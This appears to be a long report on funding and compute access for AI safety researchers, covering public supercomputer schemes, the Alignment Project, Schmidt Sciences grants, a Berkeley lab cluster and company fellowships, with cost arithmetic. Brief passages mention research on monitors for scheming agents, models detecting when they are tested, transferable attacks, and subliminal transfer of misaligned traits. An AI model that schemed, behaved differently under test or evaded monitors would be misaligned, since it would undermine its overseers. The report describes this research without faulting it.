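New York's Empire AI ties access strictly to institutions. The state scheme runs clusters for researchers at ten member institutions, who apply through an annual call. According to the University at Buffalo's *Empire AI Cluster Information*, the scheme received many more proposals in the 2025–26 cycle than the system could support. A professor with an allocation can request accounts for students, but Empire AI does not allow external collaborators on its clusters, so an independent researcher who designed an experiment with the professor would have to ask someone else to run it.

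The national schemes are more open than this because both accept applicants from nonprofits as well as universities, but neither accepts people without an organisation. NAIRR requires applicants to be at a US institution and refuses requests from personal email addresses such as Gmail. UKRI describes Gateway as open to "individual research", but the project leader's contract with an eligible organisation must last longer than the project. Every team member needs an organisational email address, so an independent researcher can't easily join someone else's application.

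These rules help the schemes check who is using an expensive public machine and hold someone responsible for misuse. They would have kept out EleutherAI in 2020, when it was a few volunteers on Discord. By the time NAIRR began, EleutherAI was an institute, and NSF named it one of the pilot's partners.

UK subsidy rules also require non-academic organisations, but not universities, to show that free compute covers only part of a project's cost when they apply to Gateway for a feasibility study or industrial research. The limit for a small organisation is 70%, so £7,000 of compute requires at least £3,000 of other spending.

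### Steady budgets and changing priorities

Public schemes can employ people whose jobs don't depend on any one research project. In September 2026, NSF awarded $35 million over five years to supercomputing centres in San Diego and Texas to run a NAIRR Operations Center. Its tasks include a single website for applications, training and help for users (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations*). CAIS offered similar help to about 20 laboratories, while NAIRR's pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years.

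The award averages $7 million a year, more than twice what CAIS spent on its cluster in 2023, but it pays for coordination, not research or new machines, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. NAIRR will still need companies and government agencies to keep contributing computing time. It doesn't pay researchers directly, and the UK's awards don't include money either.

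NAIRR's survival was uncertain. It began as a pilot under an executive order by President Biden, and Government Executive (2026) reports that the pilot was due to expire in January 2026. *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (2025) warned that the government had not fully authorised or adequately funded NAIRR. NSF has now promised to make it permanent, but has also adapted it to the new administration's aims. Bruch quotes the centre's deputy director as saying that it is specifically aligned with the Genesis Mission, a White House initiative to speed up scientific discovery with AI. NAIRR's goals still include interpretability, security and trust, so safety researchers still have a place in it, but a later administration could change the goals again.

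The UK has made a larger commitment, promising in the roadmap to spend over £1 billion to make the AIRR 20 times as powerful by 2030. This should shorten queues, but it won't necessarily help safety researchers, because ministers also said they would favour "big bets over small wins" and direct capacity towards national priorities. A team that finds a flaw in a popular model may struggle to show that its work supports the industrial strategy. Reserved capacity at the AI Security Institute avoids that problem, but makes outside researchers dependent on the Institute's priorities.

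Even so, public machines have an advantage over company credits. The UK government does not sell the models that researchers test on Isambard-AI, so it has less commercial reason than OpenAI or Anthropic to avoid unwelcome findings.

### Machines that outlast the projects

Both schemes have produced papers, and the equipment remains after each researcher's hours run out, but it needs regular replacement. The UK roadmap warned in July 2025 that most of the country's public research computing systems would reach the end of their lives within 18 months. Zenith's arrival suggests that the government will pay for replacements, though the AIRR has not had to show that anyone else would.

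It is harder to tell whether the schemes have strengthened safety organisations. San Diego, Texas, Bristol and Cambridge all had established institutions before they took on this work. Geodesic is a more interesting case because it is a small nonprofit. It was recruiting technical staff and described itself as one of few nonprofits with the compute for this research. It sought seed funding separately on Manifund. Its access to Isambard-AI was still supporting new papers in September 2026, so it is not yet clear whether it could continue without that access.

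Neither NSF nor UKRI mentions recipients' later careers when describing its scheme. However, UKRI could follow the winners and losers of each Gateway draw, because it already runs the kind of lottery that Anthropic would need to measure the effect of its own credits. Three months of compute may be too little to change many careers, and some losers will have reapplied and won. Safety projects are also probably a small minority of applicants, so UKRI would need to pool several years of draws to learn much about them.

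## The Alignment Project and Schmidt Sciences: research grants that include compute

Some research grants cover both salaries and compute, unlike awards of time on Isambard-AI or through NAIRR, which do not pay researchers. The UK AI Security Institute leads one such programme, the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems act as people intend. Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy whose grantees could use the CAIS cluster, runs another.

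### From £15 million to £27 million

The Alignment Project began on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and charities. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced grants of up to £1 million and up to £5 million in cloud credits from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Companies could seek venture capital instead of a grant. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Anthropic would also supply compute.

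OpenAI, Microsoft and other funders joined the Alignment Project in February 2026. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the new total of £27 million, and the first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications for these grants, from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The Institute shortlisted 101 proposals, about one in eight, and funded 60 of them (59%). The 41 shortlisted teams that were not funded would make a useful comparison group for studying the grants' effects.

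Dividing £27 million by 60 gives an average award of £450,000. It is unclear whether the total includes the AWS credits. If it includes all £5 million of them, the average award excluding credits is about £367,000.

### How applicants ask for compute

Applicants first submitted a short proposal, with no more than 200 words to explain their budget. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* set a deadline of 10 September 2025, with results due a week later. Some proposals will have arrived early, but reviewers probably had little time to examine compute requests at this stage.

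Shortlisted applicants then had about four weeks to write a full proposal and a detailed budget. The Institute assigned each of them a research sponsor, who advised on methods and helped match the budget to the planned work. A separate panel judged the proposals, and one of its five criteria was whether the team was likely to complete the work with the resources it had requested. Each funder could also score applications by its own criteria, so companies may have had some influence over which projects were chosen. OpenAI's membership became public only when the Institute announced the awards, so OpenAI may have had little say in the first round.

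Applicants could ask for compute as credits or as money. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) mentioned a substantial compute budget with AWS and other providers. Applicants could also request dedicated hardware if their work needed it for security or safety reasons. The Institute said it would explain later how it would divide the AWS credits.

The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* lets a team include cloud computing in its budget as an access cost, but several rules limit what it can buy:

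- Compute spending must be in proportion to the length of the project.
- A team may buy minor equipment if it uses it mainly for the project, but must deduct whatever the equipment will be worth at the end.
- The grant does not cover equipment intended for long-term use.
- The budget may not include a reserve for unexpected costs.

Suppose a team buys an A100 for $19,000 and could sell it for $12,000 when the project ends. The team can charge the grant only $7,000 and must find the other $12,000 elsewhere. This makes renting much easier than buying, so few teams will finish with machines of their own.

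The ban on reserves is awkward for experimental work, which often takes more compute than planned. A team can ask the Alignment Project for more money but may not get it. An experienced team may therefore include failed runs in the budget for its main experiments, though reviewers would have to accept the estimate.

Independent researchers had a better chance here than with the public supercomputers. The Institute said they could usually work through a host organisation that received and managed the grant. However, it wanted evidence that applicants had successfully done relevant work, so newcomers to research were less likely to win a grant. Doctoral students could take part but could not lead a project unless the host employed them.

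### How far the AWS credits go

The Institute's announcement of the awards does not include how much compute the projects requested or used. The £5 million in credits is worth about $6.7 million at the exchange rate Transformer used. At Amazon's late-2026 price for prepaid H100 capacity, $5.97 an hour, that would buy 1.1 million GPU-hours, or 18,600 for each of 60 projects.

The funded projects need very different amounts of compute, so there is no reason to divide the credits equally. An equal share would not quite cover the three-model comparison in the previous section, which would take about 21,800 H100-hours.

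Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford lead a project that could need a lot of compute. They study optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. A standard optimiser can produce a good model, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions it will reach. Silverstein and Bruno De Luca developed an alternative called Energy Conserving Descent, whose behaviour should follow a known probability distribution. If it does, researchers could estimate in advance how likely training is to produce each kind of solution. The team also wants to test whether this would help steer training away from simple but misaligned solutions.

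A single training run can't show whether results follow a distribution. Suppose the team trains a 1-billion-parameter model 20 times with the new optimiser and 20 times with a standard one. If each run is as long as Pythia-1B's, the test takes 30,720 H100-hours. At Amazon's price, this would cost about $183,000 (£138,000), nearly a third of an average award. The team's actual plan may be larger or smaller, but testing an optimiser at a realistic scale is expensive because every test involves training a model.

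Ben Van Roy, also at Stanford, leads a project that probably needs far less compute. According to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, he will develop a general mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned system that poses catastrophic risk. Much of this work is likely to be proofs and small simulations. Economists at Yale and MIT have a grant for similarly theoretical work on incentives, including how a developer might influence an AI system's behaviour by choosing what it remembers and forgets. A fixed package of GPU-hours would help either team little, whereas a grant can pay for more of their time.

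### What the awards pay for in staff

The number of years of research that a grant can fund depends on how much goes to compute:

researcher-years = (award − compute) / (yearly cost of a researcher × (1 + overhead rate))

The Alignment Project lets a host claim 20% of its labour costs for overheads, such as offices and administration, without further paperwork. If a postdoctoral researcher costs £60,000 a year to employ, or £72,000 with overheads, an average award of £450,000 pays for about six researcher-years. If the team spends £138,000 of the award on compute, the rest pays for just over four. If AWS credits cover the compute on top of the cash, the team can still fund all six.

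Some grants pay for larger teams. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026) describes an Alignment Project grant that supports five full-time researchers for two years. At the costs above, the five would cost £720,000, which is within the £1 million limit. The team will study whether models can detect when they are being tested, and plans to publish its benchmarks and code.

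Canadian awards were smaller. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that four Canadian projects will each receive up to C$165,000 a year. Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta, says its two projects have one year of funding, with the option of a second, and specialised computing resources. *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) describes separate awards of C$100,000 that support up to two postdoctoral researchers for a year. At that rate, C$165,000 would support about three.

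### Schmidt Sciences' first round

In February 2025, Schmidt Sciences announced its first AI safety grants, totalling $10 million for 27 projects. It also offered the recipients compute from CAIS and access to OpenAI's API (Schmidt Sciences, *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research*, 2025).

The average award was about $370,000. If a US postdoctoral researcher costs $90,000 a year and overheads add 10%, the award pays for 3.7 researcher-years. The average CAIS project used about $44,000 of the cluster's budget in 2023, so similar access to compute would have added roughly 12% to the value of an average award. For most grantees, the money was probably worth much more than the compute.

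Having both GPUs and API access is particularly useful for Zico Kolter's project at Carnegie Mellon University. The university's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program* describes his plan to investigate why an attack developed against one AI model often works on others. A researcher can use GPUs to develop such an attack on an open-weight model, where the gradients show which changes to the text are most effective, then test it on a closed model, which requires API access. Developing the attack with API credits alone would be much harder.

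*CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety* (Adams, 2025) describes two more projects, both at the University of Illinois. Kang is measuring how well AI agents can carry out complex cyberattacks. Li is building a virtual environment for automatically testing agents, and wants to find out what level of access to a model each kind of evaluation requires. Her results could help evaluators decide when to ask a company for more than black-box access.

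The people who fund, advise and carry out this research overlap considerably. Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, and his Schmidt project came with access to OpenAI's models. He also advises the Alignment Project, as does Yoshua Bengio, another Schmidt grantee. Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that received an Alignment Project grant to develop an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. This overlap doesn't mean that anyone chose the projects unfairly. The Institute said it would take conflicts of interest into account, and advisers may have had no role in selecting grants. But researchers without these connections might reasonably want to know who selected them.

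### Money or machine time

Schmidt Sciences opened a larger call in February 2026, with proposals due by 17 May. The grants database Granted lists two tiers of awards, one of up to $1 million and another that starts at $1 million and can exceed $5 million. Both last one to three years. It is unclear whether Schmidt Sciences has made any awards under this call.

| | Alignment Project, first round | Schmidt Sciences, 2025 | Schmidt Sciences, 2026 call |
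|---|---|---|---|
| Total funding | £27 million | $10 million | Not listed |
| Projects funded | 60 | 27 | None listed |
| Award size | Usually £50,000 to £1 million | Average of about $370,000 | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to over $5 million |
| Compute | Money, cloud credits or API credits | CAIS cluster and OpenAI API | Money or Schmidt Sciences' machines, plus API credits |
| Overheads | 20% of labour costs, or a calculated amount | Not listed | No more than 10% |

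Applicants can ask for money to spend on compute or for time on Schmidt Sciences' own machines. With money, a team can choose its hardware and supplier, but prices may rise, as they did between October 2025 and March 2026. Time on the funder's machines avoids this risk but depends on availability and the funder's terms.

Schmidt Sciences also offers help from software engineers through its Virtual Institute for Scientific Software. For academic groups without their own engineers, this help could matter as much as the compute. The call favours collaborations between several laboratories, which could share engineers and code as well as compute.

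Universities may find the 10% limit on overheads more difficult. If the limit is calculated as a share of a project's direct costs, a $1 million award leaves about $909,000 for research. At the 50% rate many US universities charge federal agencies, it would leave about $667,000. Researchers benefit from the lower rate, but the university has to cover more of the costs of offices, administration and electricity itself. The limit may also discourage a university from housing a cluster for a project, which makes the funder's machines more attractive.

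Schmidt Sciences says it is most interested in ambitious proposals for the larger tier. At the costs assumed above, a $5 million award could pay for 16 postdoctoral researchers for three years if none of it went to compute. That is enough to staff a small research institute, although several laboratories might share the award. The largest awards could do more to build an organisation than the smaller grants of 2025, but the team would still need new funding after three years.

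### How compute in a grant differs from credits

A grant pays someone to use the compute, unlike API credits or EleutherAI's donated GPUs. It can also pay for an engineer or a doctoral student, although the Alignment Project does not fund a full four-year doctorate.

Grant review should also reduce waste. A research sponsor may notice that a team has asked for 64 GPUs for an experiment that needs eight, or has forgotten to budget for testing the finished models. However, the review takes time. The Alignment Project received applications in September 2025 and announced its awards in February 2026. Anthropic reviews applications for API credits every month, so credits remain the quicker way to try out an idea.

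Teams can also get the same resources from different donors, as Geodesic did for *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. Meridian Cambridge, a separate organisation, was Geodesic's fiscal sponsor, so it could receive and manage charitable funds on Geodesic's behalf. Geodesic might be able to continue if one donor left, but it has to deal with several sets of rules and dates. A team whose salaries and compute come from one grant has less administration but can lose both at once.

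The Alignment Project normally pays monthly in arrears, after the team reports its progress, which creates a further difficulty for small organisations. An average award spread over 18 months is £25,000 a month, which the host must spend before claiming it back. A university can usually manage this, but a new nonprofit may not have the cash. The Institute can make one payment in advance in exceptional cases, and credits help because the team doesn't have to pay the cloud provider first.

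The Alignment Project's funding agreement is with the host organisation, so it ends if the lead researcher moves to another university. The grant also excludes the costs of setting up a new organisation. A team could use its results to raise money for one, but the programme mainly strengthens existing organisations. The grant does not pay for formal training, though staff may learn a great deal during the project. They will need other funding to stay once the grant ends.

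### The missing second round

In February 2026, the UK government and the UK AI Security Institute both said a second round would open that summer. In March, the Institute's *Our priority research areas* still said this was expected. By August, the Institute's *The Alignment Project* said that applications were closed and that the Institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". The page said the Institute expected to offer other academic grants, but did not explain the change.

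This matters to teams that already have grants and to more than 700 unsuccessful applicants, whom the Institute had invited to revise their proposals and try again. The Institute recommended that projects last 6 to 24 months, so the shortest may already have finished without another round to apply to. The longest will probably continue into 2028. It is therefore too early to tell how many of the researchers will find permanent posts or other funders.

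### The AI Safety Fund loses its manager

Researchers also depend on the organisations that distribute grants. The AI Safety Fund started in late 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences. The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit unrelated to Petri's maintainer Meridian Labs, managed the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the same four companies, then took over the fund.

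The AI Safety Fund kept making grants after losing its manager. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals, who received more than $5 million in total, an average of at least $455,000 each. Apollo Research received money to build monitors that look for signs of scheming in AI agents without access to the agents' internals, and the nonprofit SecureBio is testing whether agents can carry out tasks that could cause large-scale harm.

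The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly defined projects on urgent obstacles in safety and security. These may produce useful results, but they give researchers less freedom to choose their own questions. The change of manager also removed an outside organisation that had separated the companies from researchers who evaluate their products. There is no evidence that the Forum has rejected a project to protect its members, but it has more reason to do so than the Meridian Institute had.

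Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Schmidt Sciences support both the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project, so a researcher who wins a grant from the first and later moves to the second still has many of the same funders.

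## A grant for one university laboratory to buy its own compute

The Alignment Project's rules make it hard for a team to end up with machines of its own, but Open Philanthropy has twice paid for compute for Jacob Steinhardt's laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley. Steinhardt is an assistant professor who studies how to make machine-learning systems do what people intend. In May 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $2,587,634 over three years for his laboratory to buy compute. According to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley*, Steinhardt, his graduate students and other Berkeley affiliates will use it for AI safety research.

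The grant is almost as large as the $2.8 million that CAIS spent in 2023 on a cluster for 63 projects. It averages about $862,500 a year, nearly 20 times what CAIS spent per project in 2023, although a laboratory of this kind runs several projects at once.

### The cluster of 2022

The first grant went to a nonprofit, Hofvarpnir Studios, rather than to the university. Good Ventures' *Hofvarpnir Studios* records that Open Philanthropy recommended $1,443,540 over three years in March 2022. The nonprofit was to create and maintain a cluster for Steinhardt's laboratory, and researchers at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) would also use it.

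Nova DasSarma co-founded Hofvarpnir while she was Anthropic's lead systems architect. In a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, she said Hofvarpnir began with one RTX 3090, a GPU her partner Shauna had bought mostly to play a computer game. Some friends who worked on AI safety were so short of compute that they used it remotely for their research. The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund then helped the couple get their first machines online.

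They bought the components separately and planned to assemble the machines themselves, which turned out to be a mistake. One rack was a centimetre narrower than advertised, so they had to take the faceplate off a server to make it fit. They decided to buy standard, preassembled units for later expansions. Both founders had full-time jobs at Anthropic, and they were trying to hire a junior engineer to support the cluster.

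Hofvarpnir also tried to make better use of GPUs that laboratories already owned. DasSarma wrote software to schedule jobs across separate groups of machines, so that Steinhardt's students could use CHAI's GPUs when CHAI's researchers did not need them. She gave the example of a researcher who runs experiments only 20% of the time but wants to run several at once during that time.

Suppose ten researchers each have one A100, and one of them needs to do eight training runs that each take a day. Her own GPU would take eight days. If the researchers pool their GPUs and the other nine each need one 20% of the time, about seven are idle on an average day. With those and her own, she could finish all eight runs in one day. Pooling helps less just before a conference deadline, when more of the researchers need GPUs at the same time.

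CHAI had its own funding for compute. In February 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,126,160 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that works with CHAI, for an in-house cluster, other compute and a part-time system administrator. DasSarma named CHAI as one of Hofvarpnir's funders, so the two grants may have paid for some of the same machines.

### Machines or rented time

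The 2025 grant is for "purchasing compute", which could mean buying machines or renting them. The 2022 grant was explicitly for a cluster, and its three years ended about two months before the new grant began. The laboratory may therefore be replacing or expanding the old cluster, or it may have moved to a cloud provider.

If the laboratory rents at an illustrative $2 per GPU-hour, the grant would pay for 49 GPUs running all year. At the $1.60 median for chips of the A100 and H100 generations, it would pay for 62. On a one-year contract, it would pay for 58 H100s at the October 2025 price of $1.70, but only 42 at the March 2026 price of $2.35. At Amazon's prepaid price of $5.97, it would pay for 16.

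Buying could provide more compute. Suppose a new GPU costs $30,000, including its share of a server, and another $3,000 a year for electricity, space and repairs. Each GPU would then cost $39,000 over three years, so the grant would cover 66 GPUs if all the money were available at the start. The laboratory would still have them when the grant ended, but would need to find $198,000 a year to keep them running.

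### The break-even point

The choice between renting and owning depends mostly on how often researchers use the machines. An owner pays for a GPU whether or not anyone uses it, while someone who rents on demand pays only for the hours used, out of 8,760 in a year:

yearly cost of owning = purchase price / years of life + yearly running cost

yearly cost of renting = share of hours used × 8,760 × hourly rental price

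Setting the two equal gives the share of hours above which owning is cheaper:

break-even share = (purchase price / years of life + yearly running cost) / (8,760 × hourly rental price)

If a GPU costs $30,000 to buy and $3,000 a year to run, lasts four years, and would cost $2 an hour to rent, buying breaks even when the GPU is in use 60% of the time. The laboratory should buy if it expects to use the GPU for more than about 14 hours a day, averaged over the four years.

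Using actual prices for the A100 gives a similar result. Khandelwal and colleagues put its price at $19,000 in 2024, and DasSarma put it at about $24,000 in 2022. The table uses the $1.60 rental price and keeps the assumed running cost of $3,000. Some rows add half an engineer's salary, $75,000 a year, based on OpenRefine's estimate for a general developer.

| One A100 | Yearly cost of owning | Break-even share of hours |
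|---|---|---|
| $19,000, used for four years | $7,750 | 55% |
| $24,000, used for four years | $9,000 | 64% |
| $19,000, used for six years | $6,167 | 44% |
| $19,000, four years, half-time engineer for 60 GPUs | $9,000 | 64% |
| $19,000, four years, half-time engineer for 16 GPUs | $12,438 | 89% |
| $19,000, four years, half-time engineer for 8 GPUs | $17,125 | 122% |

Staff time matters most for a small cluster. With eight GPUs, the break-even share is above 100%, so renting is cheaper even if the GPUs run all the time. Many laboratories avoid this cost by having a doctoral student look after the machines, but this leaves the student less time for research. Hofvarpnir could have bought 60 A100s at the 2022 price if it had spent all of Open Philanthropy's first grant on GPUs, and a cluster of that size can justify a part-time engineer.

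DasSarma guessed that a laboratory might use its own GPUs about half the time. If she was right, most laboratories in the table would do better to rent than buy, unless they shared their machines with others who could use them when they were idle. This is a good argument for Hofvarpnir's scheduling software, but measurements of actual use would make it stronger.

The calculation overstates the case for renting in one respect, because it assumes that a researcher can rent a GPU whenever they need one. DasSarma said that Amazon's GPU servers were often unavailable just before conference deadlines. A laboratory can reserve GPUs on a one-year contract, but then it also pays for idle hours. An H100 on the March 2026 contract costs $20,586 a year, about twice the $10,500 a year for the illustrative $30,000 GPU.

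### How long a GPU stays useful

GPUs can keep working for years. Harvard's Kempner Institute installed 144 A100s in spring 2023, and its *Kempner AI Cluster* still lists them as part of the expanded 2026 cluster. The University of Chicago's *AI Cluster*, updated in May 2026, includes RTX 2080 Ti cards, which Nvidia launched in 2018. Each of those cards has only 11 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold a 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter.

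An old GPU also becomes worse value for money as faster ones appear. An H100 does about 2.25 times as much work per hour as an A100 on the Pythia-1B run, so renting an H100 for $2.35 an hour is equivalent to renting an A100 for $1.04. Compared with renting at that price, the break-even share for a $19,000 A100 with a four-year life rises from 55% to 85%.

A laboratory that already owns the A100 can recover some of the purchase price only by selling it. If the resale value is small, the laboratory need only compare the $3,000 running cost with the cost of renting. Keeping the A100 is then worthwhile if researchers use it more than a third of the time, which helps to explain why universities run old and new GPUs side by side. But the models a safety laboratory most wants to study may become too large for its machines while those machines are still economical for small experiments.

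### What the laboratory gains

Control is probably the main advantage of owning compute. At CAIS, users had to restart jobs after 48 hours and reapply after four or eight months. A laboratory with 42 H100s could repeat the Pythia-6.9B training run in about a week, and its professor could give that run priority over everything else. Students also wouldn't have to write a proposal before trying an idea that might fail.

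A three-year budget makes it easier to plan a doctoral project, which usually outlasts any of the public or company compute awards. Students can build software for one set of machines and keep using it, whereas students who switch from one donor's cloud credits to another's may have to set everything up again.

Running a cluster can also train people. DasSarma said that beginners interested in infrastructure rarely get to work on large systems, and that Hofvarpnir hoped to hire some, train them and keep them in AI safety. Academic groups seldom have engineers with these skills, so the training could be as valuable as the GPUs. It is unclear how many people Hofvarpnir trained. A laboratory that rents machines from a large cloud provider offers fewer chances to learn this work.

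### Who is left out

This kind of grant concentrates money on established researchers. Steinhardt already had a university post and a record of research supported by Open Philanthropy. In 2019, Open Philanthropy recommended $1,111,000 over three years to fund students in his research programme. It also provided $100,000 for the laboratory's operations in a separate grant. With the two compute grants, the four grants total $5.2 million, 77% of it for compute, though CHAI shared the 2022 cluster.

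Steinhardt had also worked at Open Philanthropy, according to *Jacob Steinhardt*, Schmidt Sciences' profile of him as a 2023 AI2050 fellow. The funder probably understood his work well, and few academics had published as much on AI safety, so this connection does not show unfair favouritism. But an unknown researcher with an equally good idea would have had a harder time convincing the funder to risk $2.6 million.

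Independent researchers cannot use the compute bought with the 2025 grant unless they become affiliated with Berkeley. The 2022 cluster may have reached more people, since DasSarma said Hofvarpnir was also working with researchers at UT Austin and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. But she looked for people who had already published safety research, and planned to ask existing users, including Steinhardt, who else should get access. Newcomers had a better chance of getting compute through an internship. Open Philanthropy recommended $500,000 over two years to provide interns at CHAI with stipends, software and compute.

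Universities can spread compute more widely by sharing it. Stanford's *From the lab* describes a cluster of 248 H100s that serves more than 190 research groups across all seven of its schools. That averages about 1.3 GPUs per group, although many groups will need none in a typical week and others will need dozens. If Steinhardt's laboratory rented 42 GPUs, it would have about 30 times that average. The case for concentrating so much compute is that some safety problems may appear only in large models, as DasSarma argued, and a laboratory with a thirtieth of the money could not study them. Researchers who work on small or hosted models would gain little from a cluster of this size.

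### Papers, people and Transluce

The laboratory continues to publish. ML Anthology's page for Jacob Steinhardt lists 80 papers, including *LatentQA* (2026), which trains language models to describe activations in ordinary words, and *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2025), which concerns attackers who combine individually safe models. Both are relevant to the grant's purpose, but there is no good evidence of which papers used the compute it paid for.

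Dates can rule out some papers as products of the grant. The 2025 paper appeared at ICML, which had a January submission deadline, so the team must have done most of the work before the grant. *LatentQA* appeared at ICLR 2026, which had an autumn deadline, but the project may have started much earlier. Papers with authors at several institutions are even harder to attribute, because any of the institutions could have supplied the GPUs. A line in each paper naming the cluster and the GPU-hours used would solve the problem.

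*Jacob Steinhardt*, a profile by MATS, a mentoring programme for safety researchers, describes Steinhardt as founder and chief executive of Transluce while still on Berkeley's faculty. Transluce is a safety nonprofit that builds open tools for understanding frontier AI systems, and it was one of the four organisations that OpenAI chose for its embedded assessments. The profile does not connect Transluce with the compute grants. Steinhardt's reputation, colleagues and experience could all have helped him start it, and he would have had most of these without a cluster.

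Good Ventures' announcements do not cover his students' later careers, so it is unclear how many stayed in AI safety or founded organisations themselves. Berkeley could find out fairly easily, since a laboratory has far fewer members than the CAIS cluster had users. Even a high proportion might not be due to the grant, because students who choose a safety laboratory are likely to want a career in safety already.

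### After the grant ends in 2028

Open Philanthropy's renewal in 2025 suggests that it was satisfied with the first three years, but also means that the laboratory still depended on the same funder for compute. Hofvarpnir had several donors in 2022, but it is unclear whether anyone else now shares the cost of the laboratory's compute, or whether Hofvarpnir and its machines are still operating.

The university will probably keep paying Steinhardt, and other grants may support his students. His laboratory could therefore survive losing its compute budget, whereas a small independent group might not. If the laboratory bought GPUs, it could continue some of its experiments for several years on a much smaller budget, but if it rented them, it will need another $862,500 a year to continue at the same scale.

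## Fellowships that combine compute with pay and mentoring

Fellowships offer pay, a mentor and a compute budget for a few months. They suit people such as software engineers who want to move into safety research but may not be able to give up a salary to find out whether the work suits them. These people usually have neither a university place nor a supervisor, which is how Steinhardt's students at Berkeley get access to their laboratory's compute. Anthropic and OpenAI each run a fellowship. MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security), a nonprofit, runs a larger programme with mentors from many organisations.

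### Anthropic's programme in 2025 and 2026

The Anthropic Fellows Program began in March 2025 as a pilot for 10 to 15 people. Anthropic mainly wanted to help mid-career technical professionals move into AI safety research. Its staff had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators in the previous year, and many had led to papers at leading venues. Fellows would work full-time with Anthropic researchers for six months without becoming employees. Anthropic hoped each fellow would finish as first or joint first author of a safety paper.

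Anthropic paid the first fellows $2,100 a week. It also set aside about $10,000 per fellow per month for research costs, including compute and human data (such as people's ratings of a model's answers). Fellows shared this money, so someone with an expensive experiment could presumably spend more than the average.

For the cohorts that started in May and July 2026, Anthropic shortened the fellowship to four months and raised the stipend to $3,850 a week. The compute budget rose to about $15,000 a month, plus other research expenses. The fellowship also now covers a wider range of research. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* lists five workstreams, including machine-learning systems and reinforcement learning as well as safety, so some of the newest fellows may not be doing safety research.

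Anthropic's researchers pitch project ideas to the fellows, and each fellow chooses one and develops it with the mentor. Fellows work from shared offices in Berkeley or London, which the mentors visit, or remotely from the US, UK or Canada. Constellation, which hosts safety researchers in Berkeley, runs the office there and handles applications. Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for fellows, so they must already have the right to work in one of those three countries.

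Most of the fellows' research uses open models and public APIs instead of Anthropic's internal systems. A fellow therefore has roughly the same depth of access as any other outsider, but has far more money to spend and can ask an experienced researcher for advice. Relying on open models and public APIs also makes the results easier to check, since another team that can afford the compute can repeat an experiment without Anthropic's permission.

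### The price of one place

Four months is about 17.4 weeks, so the cost of a 2026 place is:

stipend = 17.4 × $3,850 ≈ $67,000

compute = 4 × $15,000 = $60,000

The total is about $127,000 before benefits, office space and mentors' time. If a mentor spends two hours a week with a fellow and Anthropic values that time at $500 an hour, mentoring adds $17,000.

The compute alone is worth $60,000, as much as sixty of the $1,000 credit grants that Anthropic and OpenAI offer. The total was the same in 2025, when fellows had $10,000 a month for six months, although that budget also had to cover other research costs. Most of the additional spending on each place has gone to pay, as the stipend for a whole fellowship rose from about $55,000 to $67,000 even though the fellowship became two months shorter.

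At the median price for A100-generation GPUs, $60,000 buys 37,500 GPU-hours, slightly more than the average CAIS project could have used in a year. The same amount would pay for 66 runs of the 100-task agent test described earlier, while a credit grant pays for one. A fellow can therefore compare several models and repeat runs that go wrong.

### Teaching a model to like owls

In one of the programme's best-known projects, Alex Cloud and Minh Le studied what Anthropic calls subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to that trait. Their mentors included Samuel Marks and Owain Evans.

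In the basic experiment, a "teacher" model with a preference for owls generates sequences of numbers, and the researchers fine-tune a "student" model on them. The student also develops a preference for owls, although the data contained only numbers. Misaligned behaviour can spread in the same way, even when the data is rigorously filtered. The effect appears only when the teacher and student started from the same base model.

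Developers often train models on text that other models wrote. Even if a developer removes every visibly harmful passage, training on the rest might still pass on a fault from the model that wrote it.

The researchers needed compute to generate the numbers, fine-tune the students and test them. Each new trait, filter or pair of base models requires another student, so the number of training runs grows quickly, but each run can be cheap. At the rate EleutherAI trained Pythia-6.9B, fine-tuning a model of that size on 10 million tokens would take a little over one A100-hour. If each student took five A100-hours, to cover generation, testing and less efficient training, 500 students would cost about $4,000.

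The team may have used larger models or more data, so this is not an estimate of what it actually spent. But it suggests that a fellow could do this kind of study for much less than $60,000. Being able to spend the budget on GPUs or any company's API probably helped more than the size of the budget, since credits for Claude alone would not have paid for the fine-tuning.

### OpenAI's first cohort

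OpenAI (2026) announced its Safety Fellowship in April as a pilot. It runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows receive a monthly stipend, compute support and mentoring from OpenAI staff. They can work alongside other fellows at Constellation's Berkeley office or remotely. By the end, they should have produced something substantial, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset.

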